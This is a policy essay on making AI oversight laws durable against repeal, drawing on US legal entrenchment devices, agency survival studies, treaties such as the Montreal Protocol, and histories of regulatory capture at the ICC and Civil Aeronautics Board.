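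Posner and Vermeule are probably right that the Constitution's text does not settle the question. But they accept that the Supreme Court treats the rule as an axiom, so drafters should not rely on the Court changing its mind. They can safely assume that a statute will stay in force until Congress repeals it, and that a clause forbidding repeal will give it no further protection.

An oversight law may be slightly harder to repeal if it says that later laws override it only when they do so expressly. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make rules, has such a clause. Congress can still override the Act implicitly, but the clause discourages judges from reading a vague later statute as an accidental repeal. A similar clause in an AI law would push opponents to name the duty they wanted to remove.

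### Amendments, contracts and special procedures

A constitutional amendment binds later Congresses, but it needs two thirds of both chambers and 38 of the 50 states. Even if ratified, it may not last. The Eighteenth Amendment prohibited the alcohol trade from January 1920. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923, and the states had ratified the amendment's repeal by the end of 1933. *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* offers a general explanation: if voters' views keep moving in one direction, an entrenched law eventually becomes as unstable as an ordinary one, and less popular.

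State ballot measures are more practical. In 2020 California's voters created a privacy regulator, guaranteed it at least $10 million a year, and allowed the legislature to amend the law only in ways that further its purpose. These terms legally protect a technology regulator, although Congress could still override the state law.

Governments can also bind themselves by contract, at least to the extent that they must pay if they later change the policy. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators could not afford to close every failing lender, so they promised lenient accounting to persuade healthier firms to take some over. The firms could count "supervisory goodwill", the amount by which the purchase price exceeded the value of a lender's assets, towards the capital they had to hold.

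Congress banned this accounting in 1989, and regulators then seized two of the three firms in the *Winstar* case. The Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages, but the new law stayed in force. Souter borrowed an example from Oliver Wendell Holmes, an earlier justice, in which someone who promises that it will rain tomorrow cannot control the weather but can agree to pay if it stays dry. Many similar claims followed, according to the Justice Department (1998).

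An AI regulator could sign ten-year contracts with independent testing laboratories. If the contracts left out the usual federal clause that allows cheap cancellation, the government would owe the laboratories money if a later Congress ended the tests. The sums would be too small to stop a determined majority. Contracts could entrench leniency much more strongly. If the government promised a developer stable rules in return for building data centres, it might owe billions for tightening those rules, so an AI law should forbid officials from making such promises.

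Special procedures offer even weaker protection. Posner and Vermeule's best American example is the Senate rule that requires 60 votes to end most debates, because the rules also require a supermajority to end debate on changing it. But in 2013 and 2017, after their article appeared, simple majorities reinterpreted the rule to exempt nominations. Similarly, the Budget Control Act of 2011 capped spending for a decade and imposed automatic cuts if Congress exceeded the caps, but each of the next three Congresses relaxed the caps. Doran calls this "soft entrenchment", which puts an obstacle in a later majority's way without binding it.

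### Building a constituency for the law

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) describes three ways to protect a policy without legally barring its repeal. Politicians can strengthen its supporters or weaken its opponents, change who belongs to the political community, or move decisions to a friendlier institution. In 2011, for example, Wisconsin's Republicans cut the bargaining powers of public-sector unions, which usually campaign for Democrats. President Franklin Roosevelt funded Social Security through deductions from wages so that workers would feel they had earned their pensions and, he boasted, "no damn politician" could ever scrap the program.

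An AI oversight law does not pay people regular benefits. If it works, its main benefit is preventing certain disasters, and voters rarely credit a law for disasters that did not happen. It therefore needs other defenders. Levinson and Sachs use the example of a climate law with tradeable emissions permits, which would create interest groups with a stake in keeping the system. The licensed verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act could defend an AI oversight law for a similar reason, because repeal would destroy most of their business. However, they would also lobby for more audits whether or not those audits improved safety.

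Companies sometimes defend a rule after they have paid to comply with it. By 2018 American power companies had spent more than $18 billion to meet a 2012 limit on mercury and other toxic emissions. When the Trump administration reconsidered the rule's legal basis, the main industry groups asked it to leave the limit in place. In 2020 the administration withdrew the finding that had justified the rule but kept the limit.

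Running costs have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer has spent $200 million on a testing centre that costs $50 million a year to run. Repeal would save the developer $50 million a year but would also spare a new rival the $200 million. The developer will defend the law only if holding back that rival is worth more than $50 million a year. A law with high initial costs and low running costs should therefore win more support from the companies it covers, though partly for the bad reason that it keeps competitors out.

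Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, argues that the cost of adjusting to a new law can justify making laws harder to change. The argument weakens if adjusting to a small change costs about as much as adjusting to a large one, because an outdated law then needs one large revision, and entrenchment encourages small ones. This probably applies to technical rules for AI, since they become outdated quickly and any revision may force developers to rebuild their testing systems. This favours entrenching the duty to test and leaving the testing methods easy to change.

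Moving decisions to a friendlier institution has become less reliable. Levinson and Sachs suggest that a climate coalition could delegate power to the Environmental Protection Agency, which might resist political change better than Congress. The Supreme Court has since let presidents dismiss the heads of most agencies at will, so a law that delegates everything to one agency depends heavily on who is president. The law would be harder to undermine if several bodies could enforce it, because an opponent would have to stop each of them.

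Committee chairs and the Senate's 60-vote threshold also protect a law, but they protect some parts better than others. Budget bills can pass without 60 votes, as the cut to the consumer bureau's funding did, but they are supposed to deal only with taxes and spending. Congress can therefore cut the budget of the agency that checks the tests more easily than it can repeal a duty to test models.

### Letting people sue

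A private right of action lets people sue an offender without waiting for the government. In *The Litigation State* (2010), the political scientist Sean Farhang argued that Congress relies more on private lawsuits when it distrusts the president who would otherwise enforce the law. The Democratic majorities that take over in January will be familiar with that concern.

Biometric privacy law shows how much a private right of action can matter. Illinois passed a law in 2008 that lets people sue companies for collecting fingerprints or face scans without consent, for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 that only its attorney general can enforce, and no attorney general brought a case under it until 2022. That case, against Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled for $1.4 billion, so public enforcement can also be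 powerful once an official decides to act.

The Illinois law's success also provoked a reaction. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that every scan was a separate violation, and White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it might owe its employees $17 billion. The next year the legislature limited each person to one award but kept the right to sue.

In *Rights and Retrenchment* (2017), Stephen Burbank and Farhang found a similar pattern in four decades of attempts to discourage private lawsuits under federal law. Opponents of these lawsuits mostly failed in Congress, where taking rights away required an open vote, but did much better in the Supreme Court, through technical rulings that few voters followed.

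Plaintiffs in federal court must show a concrete harm, which would limit who could sue under an AI law. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other companies sue over the false label, because the rest had suffered no concrete harm from it. Someone who merely knows that a developer skipped a safety test probably could not sue in federal court. Congress would do better to give the right to sue to people with an obvious injury, such as dismissed whistleblowers and the owners of systems that a model has broken into. State courts set their own rules on who may sue, and some are less strict.

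### Which laws and agencies last

Many government agencies don't last, though political scientists used to think that almost all of them did. David Lewis (2002) counted the agencies created after 1946 and found that 62% had gone by 1997, often after a change in political control. Herbert Kaufman had earlier found that 148 of the 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923 (85%) were still there in 1973, but his method missed any agency that started and ended between those years.

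*Political Learning from Rare Events*, which Lewis co-wrote, models how politicians decide to close an agency. Closure is hard to reverse, so they first wait to see how the agency performs. The risk of closure should therefore rise at first and fall later, contrary to an older theory that agencies become safer with age. On this model, a new AI office would be in most danger after a few years, once politicians had seen enough of its work to judge it.

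Federal programmes can also end. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that programmes were cut, changed or closed more often when control of Congress switched parties. It covered 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik put the risk that a programme changes or ends at 4 to 5% a year during its first decade. If that risk is constant, between 34% and 40% of programmes would change or end within ten years.

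Policies that voters approve directly may last longer. *How long do policy changes matter*, a summary of research on referendums, estimates that half of a vote's effect remains after about 50 years. At a steady rate, only 13% would disappear in the first decade. This is not strictly comparable with the rate at which programmes end, because a programme can change a great deal without ending. Policies in the referendum study also lasted less well if public interest in them grew after the vote, though the difference was modest. Interest in AI is likely to grow, which suggests that AI laws would be somewhat less durable than average.

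Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan (2008) found that major laws passed under divided government were more likely to be amended later. Any federal AI law passed in the next two years will be passed under divided government. But an amendment can strengthen a law, as Congress strengthened drug regulation in 1938 and 1962, so amendment is a poor measure of whether oversight survives.

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) comes closest to explaining why some reforms last. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut tax rates and removed many special exemptions. No particular group gained from keeping the tax code simple, and Congress soon began adding exemptions again. Airline deregulation lasted because it changed the industry. New airlines entered, old ones reorganised their routes, and Congress closed the agency that had set fares, so nobody could easily restore the old system.

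These studies suggest that an AI law should quickly change how companies work and give someone a reason to defend it. They are weaker evidence about particular legal devices. Laws with many supporters tend to get better legal protection, so it is hard to tell whether the protection or the support kept them in force.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law's supporters win a second vote, and opponents can end the law by delaying that vote. Broadband Breakfast reported that the June 2026 House draft would have ended both its duties on developers and its freeze on the broadest state powers over AI after three years unless Congress renewed them.

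The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 also began with a three-year limit. It barred states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access, or taxes that singled out online commerce. Congress let it lapse twice but revived it in 2001 and 2004, then extended it in 2007 and several times after that. In February 2016 Congress made the ban permanent, at the expense of state treasuries. By then most households had internet access, and few politicians wanted to be responsible for a new tax on it.

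By contrast, the federal ban on certain semi-automatic rifles expired in September 2004, even though polls showed majority support for it. Congress had passed it in 1994 with a ten-year limit, so the gun lobby only needed Congress not to renew it.

The House draft's freeze on state laws resembled the internet tax ban, because it would have spared a growing industry from state rules. The draft's audits were more like the rifle ban, since the companies that would have paid for them would have welcomed their repeal. If Congress could renew the two separately, the freeze might become permanent while the audits lapsed. A drafter could prevent this by making the freeze end whenever the audits do, which would give developers a reason to support both.

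Sunset clauses suit details that are likely to be wrong, such as a compute threshold or a list of approved tests. A compulsory review is safer for the regulator's basic authority, because the law stays in force if Congress ignores the results.

### Is political entrenchment democratic?

People who vote in 2040 will have had no say in a law passed in 2027, and they will know much more about AI. Levinson and Sachs show why the usual defence of political entrenchment, that later voters can still repeal the law, is incomplete. Social Security, for example, is harder to abolish than many laws with formal safeguards. If constraining later voters is wrong, it is hard to see why using interest groups to do it should be better than using a two-thirds rule.

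The defence is more convincing for features that merely make repeal visible. A clause that requires opponents to name the duty they are removing takes no power from a later majority, and it helps voters see what their representatives are doing. Creating an audit industry that will lobby for its own survival is harder to justify, because the lobbying will continue even if the audits prove useless.

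Rappaport and McGinnis's symmetry test also applies here. An AI law that passes with 60 votes in the Senate and needs 60 to repeal gives the Congress that passes it no special advantage over later ones. That is a reason to seek support from both parties and to avoid using a budget bill, even if a simple majority could pass the law that way.

### A checklist for drafters

Opponents have to act publicly to undo the features at the top of the table, but the features at the bottom can fail without anyone announcing a decision.

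| Feature | What an opponent has to do | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| State law passed by ballot | Win another public vote, or persuade Congress to override the law | Let the legislature strengthen the law but not weaken it |
| Core duty in a federal statute | Pass a repeal through both chambers, usually with 60 senators | Require any repeal to name the duty |
| Enforcement by states | Pass a law to remove it, or persuade each state to stop | Give every state attorney general the power to sue |
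| Private right to sue | Vote to remove it, or persuade judges to narrow it | Give it to people with a concrete injury |
| Fixed levy | Cut it in a budget bill with a simple majority | Keep a reserve |
| Contracts with testing laboratories | Cancel them and pay damages | Leave out the cheap cancellation clause |
| Agency rule | Publish a draft, answer comments and defend the change in court | Put a minimum duty in the statute |
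| Duty with a sunset clause | Delay until it expires | Make benefits to developers expire with it |
| Enforcement by one agency | Stop opening cases | Require a minimum number of inspections and publish the results |

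## Using treaties to hold governments to oversight

A legislature that weakens its own law normally has to worry only about reactions at home. If a treaty commits the country to keeping the law, weakening it also breaks the treaty, and the other governments that signed can retaliate.

Suppose the United States, the European Union and Japan agreed to require independent tests of frontier models and to buy AI services only from countries that did the same. Congress could still repeal the American testing law, but American developers would then lose their European and Japanese customers. Even developers that disliked the tests would have a reason to oppose repeal.

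A treaty can also counter the argument that domestic rules help foreign competitors. If China accepted the same duties as the United States, and each country could verify the other's compliance, American developers could no longer argue that safety tests let China catch up. But they could make that argument again as soon as anyone suspected China of cheating.

### Leaving a treaty

Many treaties let a party leave on a few months' notice. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let more than 30 member countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. On 22 May 2020 the Trump administration gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, accusing Russia of restricting flights. Congress had recently passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before any such notice. The administration ignored the law, which the Justice Department called unconstitutional.

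The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on 22 November 2020, 19 days after Trump lost the election. The Air Force retired its surveillance planes in 2021, President Biden decided not to rejoin, and Russia left too. If the treaty had required eight months' notice instead of six, Biden would have taken office before the notice period ended and could have cancelled the withdrawal.

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate, or 67 senators, to approve a treaty. Democrats will have 56 senators in January, so they would need at least 11 Republican votes to approve an AI treaty. The Constitution has no rule for leaving a treaty. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power to end treaties. In practice, a president can withdraw from a treaty without the Senate's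 approval.

A treaty may also have no effect in domestic courts. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned an international ruling that the United States must review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners. The Supreme Court agreed that the United States had an international obligation to comply, but held that the ruling did not bind Texas courts unless Congress passed a law. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners, that August. Congress can also override a treaty with a later statute. A treaty can therefore make an oversight law harder to abandon, but it can't replace the law.

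### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for a treaty that became stricter. It covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It first required modest cuts, and its members then tightened the limits twice in five years.

| Where the parties agreed | Limit on the main CFCs in developed countries, as a share of 1986 levels |
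|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from 1989, 80% from 1993, 50% from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

They could move this quickly because the protocol let a two-thirds majority speed up the cuts, provided those countries accounted for at least half of consumption. The faster cuts bound every party within months, without new ratification. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

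In 1990 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to tighten its rules whenever the parties sped up a phase-out. This requirement mattered because a federal appeals court held in 2006 that the parties' decisions on exemptions for a pesticide were not law that American courts could enforce.

The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from them and, later, stop selling CFCs to them. Poorer countries that joined got ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, money to help them do so. The fund began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined, which both did by 1992.

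Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 98% from 1990 levels. Scientists advising the parties expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition around 2066.

DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation and dropped most of its research on substitutes around 1980. In September 1986 it supported international limits because it feared that Congress would otherwise restrict American companies alone, and because it hoped to sell substitutes. As late as early March 1988, its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

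AI developers would find such a change much harder, because CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas frontier models bring in nearly all of Anthropic's. A secret training run is also harder to detect than illegal CFC production, because it leaves no comparable trace in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012, and air samples from South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. Emissions then fell as China cracked down on illegal producers.

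### Nuclear control after the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines onward. The authority would have inspectors, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only when the system was working.

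The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. It secured no control, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Later agreements were less demanding. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helped countries use nuclear power and checked that they did not use it for military purposes. At first it could inspect only the plants and materials that a government had agreed to open to inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required every member without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all its nuclear material. In return, those members got help with civilian nuclear power. The five recognised nuclear powers kept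 their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them now. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because American promises to defend allies also discouraged some countries from building a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a bomb three years later.

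Inspection also had gaps. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at sites it had never declared. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity, but each country chooses whether to accept it.

### The first AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three by Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026, but only the EU had ratified the treaty, so it still needed at least four more ratifications.

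The treaty's duties concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it sets no limits on frontier training. Governments can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway promised to apply the treaty's main chapters to them, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The EU declared it would apply the treaty to companies through its AI Act. This gives the EU a modest extra reason to keep the Act, but the treaty would probably allow a much weaker version.

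The United States signed the treaty under Biden but has not ratified it, and is unlikely to do so soon. In November President Trump said the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### An AI agency and a chip agreement

Belfield proposes two institutions modelled on the nuclear ones. An International AI Agency would monitor how countries regulate frontier developers, promote research and share its benefits. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Governments would first number each chip and record it in a registry, then use random audits to check where the chips had gone.

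Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods because fewer companies make them. Many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

The agreement would give a country that imports its chips a strong incentive to keep its oversight law, since repealing it would cut off its own developers' supply. It would work less well on the United States, whose companies design the leading chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could in theory put pressure on the United States, because chip production depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, but both rely on American military support.

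China may also want the chips less than it used to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s because China was developing its own chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Having the agency both promote and inspect would carry another risk, since a similar dual mission compromised America's first nuclear regulator.

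### Checking what developers report

An AI treaty based on training compute would currently depend on developers' self-reported figures. Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor or control compute through hardware and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. These include chips that count their own operations and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop controls on the chips themselves, and another four years to get them into wide enough use. If the companies started in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then, chip production may have spread to more countries, which would make it harder to require the controls everywhere.

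Cruder checks are available now. Inspectors could examine cloud companies' billing records and electricity use, or look for undeclared data centres with infrared cameras. Software has identified AI training among other computing jobs with 95% accuracy. Suppose it checked 10,000 jobs, 100 of them AI training, and misclassified 5% of each kind. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so fewer than one in six flagged jobs would be AI training. Nobody has systematically tested whether the software works against a developer trying to hide its training.

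Ansari suggests settling for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, since tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. The IAEA's seals on nuclear material work this way. Until such hardware exists, an AI treaty would do better to cover things inspectors can already see, such as the location, power supply and security of large data centres.

### What the United States and China have agreed

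The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under this arrangement during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe exchanges of views and contain no limits on developers.

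The incident channel could still encourage domestic regulation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. Congress hasn't passed one, so the US government might have nothing to share. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

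Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but no written statement from the meeting included this. China's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024.

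The governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump expects to see Xi at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs could end it. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and in late November Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on China, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports. Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calling an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

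### Broad and weak, or narrow and strict

Governments could start with a weak treaty that many countries would sign, or a strict one among a few. The Montreal Protocol is the best argument for starting with a weak treaty. The main producers of ozone-depleting chemicals joined because the first limits were modest, and they then tightened the rules together. Wide membership also leaves companies fewer places to move to avoid the rules.

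But weak treaties often stay weak. The UN climate convention of 1992 set no binding emissions cuts, and because its members have never agreed on general voting rules, they normally need consensus to strengthen it. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that countries mostly obey treaties because treaties require little they wouldn't have done anyway. Governments could likewise comply fully with a broad AI treaty without changing what they do.

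Few countries can train frontier models, so a strict agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers. Two governments can also agree to inspections that a group of dozens would reject. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

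A strict treaty among American allies might last longer, and countries could join later if they accepted its rules. But if China stayed outside, American developers could keep arguing that the rules helped a rival. The allies would also need the United States, whose current president opposes international regulation. For now, Washington and Beijing seem willing to sign a weak agreement at most, so its value would depend on how easily they could strengthen it.

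These clauses would matter most in either kind of treaty:

| Clause | Precedent | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | The Montreal Protocol's parties can speed up cuts by a two-thirds vote | A two-thirds vote can add a test or widen coverage, but weakening a duty takes a new treaty |
| Notice period | Three months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, six for Open Skies, a year for the Montreal Protocol | Two years, so that a president who gives notice late in a term leaves the final decision to a successor |
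| Trade measures | Montreal's members stopped trading CFCs with non-members | No sales of advanced chips to countries without certified oversight, including any that withdraw |
| Inspection | The IAEA's 1997 model agreement covers undeclared activity | Regular visits to declared data centres, and a right to visit suspected ones |

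## Keeping an entrenched regulator from serving the industry

The most serious objection to early entrenchment is that treaties, fixed levies and laws that are hard to repeal would protect a bad regulator as well as a good one. If AI developers gained control of an agency with entrenched powers, the public would struggle to repair it. The public might even be worse off than with no regulator, because a captured licensing body can keep new competitors out of the market.

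*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, distinguishes strong capture from weak capture. Capture is strong if the public would gain from abolishing the regulation, and weak if the industry has reduced the regulation's benefits but the public is still better off with it. Critics who say that a captured AI regulator would be worse than none are predicting strong capture. Weak capture calls for reform, which entrenchment can obstruct.

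### How industries gain control

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Companies want favours that only governments can grant, such as limits on new competitors, and politicians want votes and campaign money. Companies can also organise more easily than their customers. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $5 a year each and gives that $500 million to five companies. Each company gains $100 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of lobbying, but few customers will bother to oppose a rule that costs them $5.

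Another economist, Bruce Yandle, added that companies often have sincere allies. Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that such alliances need not be cynical. Safety groups that campaign for AI licensing could unintentionally help the largest developers in the same way.

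The political scientist Marver Bernstein had described a slower process in 1955. Public anger leads to a new commission, which at first fights for the public against better-funded companies. Then voters lose interest, and the commissioners tire of conflict and start to treat the industry's health as their responsibility. Eventually the commission mostly defends existing arrangements. If Stigler is right that the industry shapes the law before it passes, early entrenchment makes a bad bargain permanent. Bernstein's account implies instead that the agency starts well and that the law needs some way to stop it from declining.

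Capture can also happen without any exchange of favours. Officials who learn a subject from a company's engineers may come to see its problems as the engineers do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

### Proving capture

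A rule that pleases a large company may still be a good rule. To prove capture, according to Carpenter and Moss, an investigator must show what the public interest required, that the policy departed from it in the industry's favour, and that the industry intended and caused the departure. The first step is usually the hardest. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about which rules serve the public.

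### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, after farmers and merchants complained that railways overcharged them. *The Marasmus of the ICC* (Huntington, 1952) describes how the commission relied on those groups for support until the First World War, and refused or sharply cut most of the rate increases that railways requested. After the war those groups lost interest or influence, and the commission turned to the railways for support. The lawyer Richard Olney had predicted in the 1890s that it would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people".

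The railways became the commission's most loyal defenders. In 1950 President Truman proposed nearly identical reorganisations of several agencies. Railway witnesses dominated the hearings, and the Senate rejected the plan for the commission by 66 votes to 13. Five days later the Senate let the plans for two other commissions go ahead.

The railways also wanted the commission to regulate their competitors. In 1932 the commission admitted that shippers had almost no interest in having it control what trucks charged. The demand came mainly from railways, which wanted minimum prices for trucking. Farm organisations, most industrial shippers and most truckers opposed the idea, but Congress gave the commission power over trucks in 1935 and over inland barges in 1940.

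Huntington also compares freight rates with wholesale prices, setting both at 100 in 1913.

| Year | Freight rates | Wholesale prices | Rates relative to prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–29 | about 165 | about 140 | 18% higher |
| 1945 | 173.8 | 151.6 | 15% higher |
| 1949 | 231.2 | 222.1 | 4% higher |
| 1950 | 229.5 | 231.4 | 1% lower |

He calls the gap the price of the railways' support. By 1950 inflation had closed it, though he thinks the commission served the railways well even by keeping rates level with inflation. The comparison also depends on 1913 being a fair starting point. The Wilson Quarterly's *Killing the Railroads* summarises the writer Phillip Longman's almost opposite complaint about how the commission handled a 1910 request for higher rates. If the commission was holding rates too low before the war, some of the later increase was a correction.

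The trucking law is better evidence of capture. The people who paid for freight opposed it, the commission knew they had not asked for it, and railway representatives helped draft it.

Huntington concluded that a commission that depends on one industry has lost its reason to be independent, and he wanted to move the work of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) into the Commerce Department. His critic Ernest Williams disliked that plan, but Huntington pointed out in *The ICC Re-Examined* that Williams did not defend the commission's existence. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision has since given presidents much of the control Huntington wanted. But presidential control is no guarantee against capture, since an industry can lobby the president, as Nvidia did over chip exports.

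Congress took away many of the Interstate Commerce Commission's powers in 1980 and closed it at the end of 1995, 43 years after Huntington's article. The railways got favours in return for defending the commission, which is a reason not to rely on developers to defend an AI law.

### How Congress closed the airline board

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which protected established airlines for four decades, received 79 applications between 1950 and 1974 from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic services, and granted none of them. The board had no authority over flights within a single state. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas charged roughly half as much as the airlines it regulated for trips of similar length, so critics could show what passengers were losing.

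Senator Edward Kennedy publicised that comparison at hearings in 1975. Inflation had made high fares unpopular, and consumer groups and free-market conservatives both wanted change. The airlines had gained less from protection than it might seem, because they had spent much of the extra income competing for passengers with meals and frequent, half-empty flights. United, the largest airline, came to support deregulation, but most of the others resisted it.

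In 1977 President Carter made the economist Alfred Kahn the board's chairman. Kahn approved discount fares and opened routes to more airlines before Congress changed the law, so the remaining airlines could no longer rely on the old system. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended the board's control over routes in 1981 and over fares in 1983, and the board closed at the start of 1985.

Kahn could act before Congress did because the 1938 statute left routes and fares largely to the board's judgment. If the statute had allowed the board only to tighten its rules, he would have had to wait for Congress. A clause that allows only tightening can protect an AI safety test from a hostile agency head, but it would also stop a good one from dismantling a cartel.

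Closing the board did not end safety regulation, because Congress had moved the safety rules to the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958. An AI law could similarly entrench duties to test models and report incidents, while leaving any limit on the number of developers easy to remove.

### Would a licence protect the largest developers?

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and opponent of licensing, thinks the harm would be hard to reverse. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model impossible to misuse, so a regulator that insists on safety will let the public use only a restricted service while a few companies keep the full model. Those companies can extend their lead by using it to build better models. New competitors must ask a licensing board for permission, so everyone who wants power will try to control the board.

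Howard would regulate dangerous uses of AI but not its development, because he thinks a model cannot do harm until someone uses it. The Hugging Face breach weakens that argument, because it involved an unreleased model that OpenAI was still testing. His worry about concentration is harder to dismiss. A duty to keep model weights secure would place little burden on OpenAI and Anthropic, which already keep their weights private, but it could stop a competitor from publishing its own.

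However, OpenAI and Anthropic grew large without an American licensing requirement, and the cost of training already keeps most competitors out. A $10 million licence application would add 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run but double the cost of a $10 million run, so a licence needs a threshold high enough to exempt companies doing the smaller runs. Ball, who opposes a central regulator, also observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

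### What people who work on AI policy fear

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most.

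| Form of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of those thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Most did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

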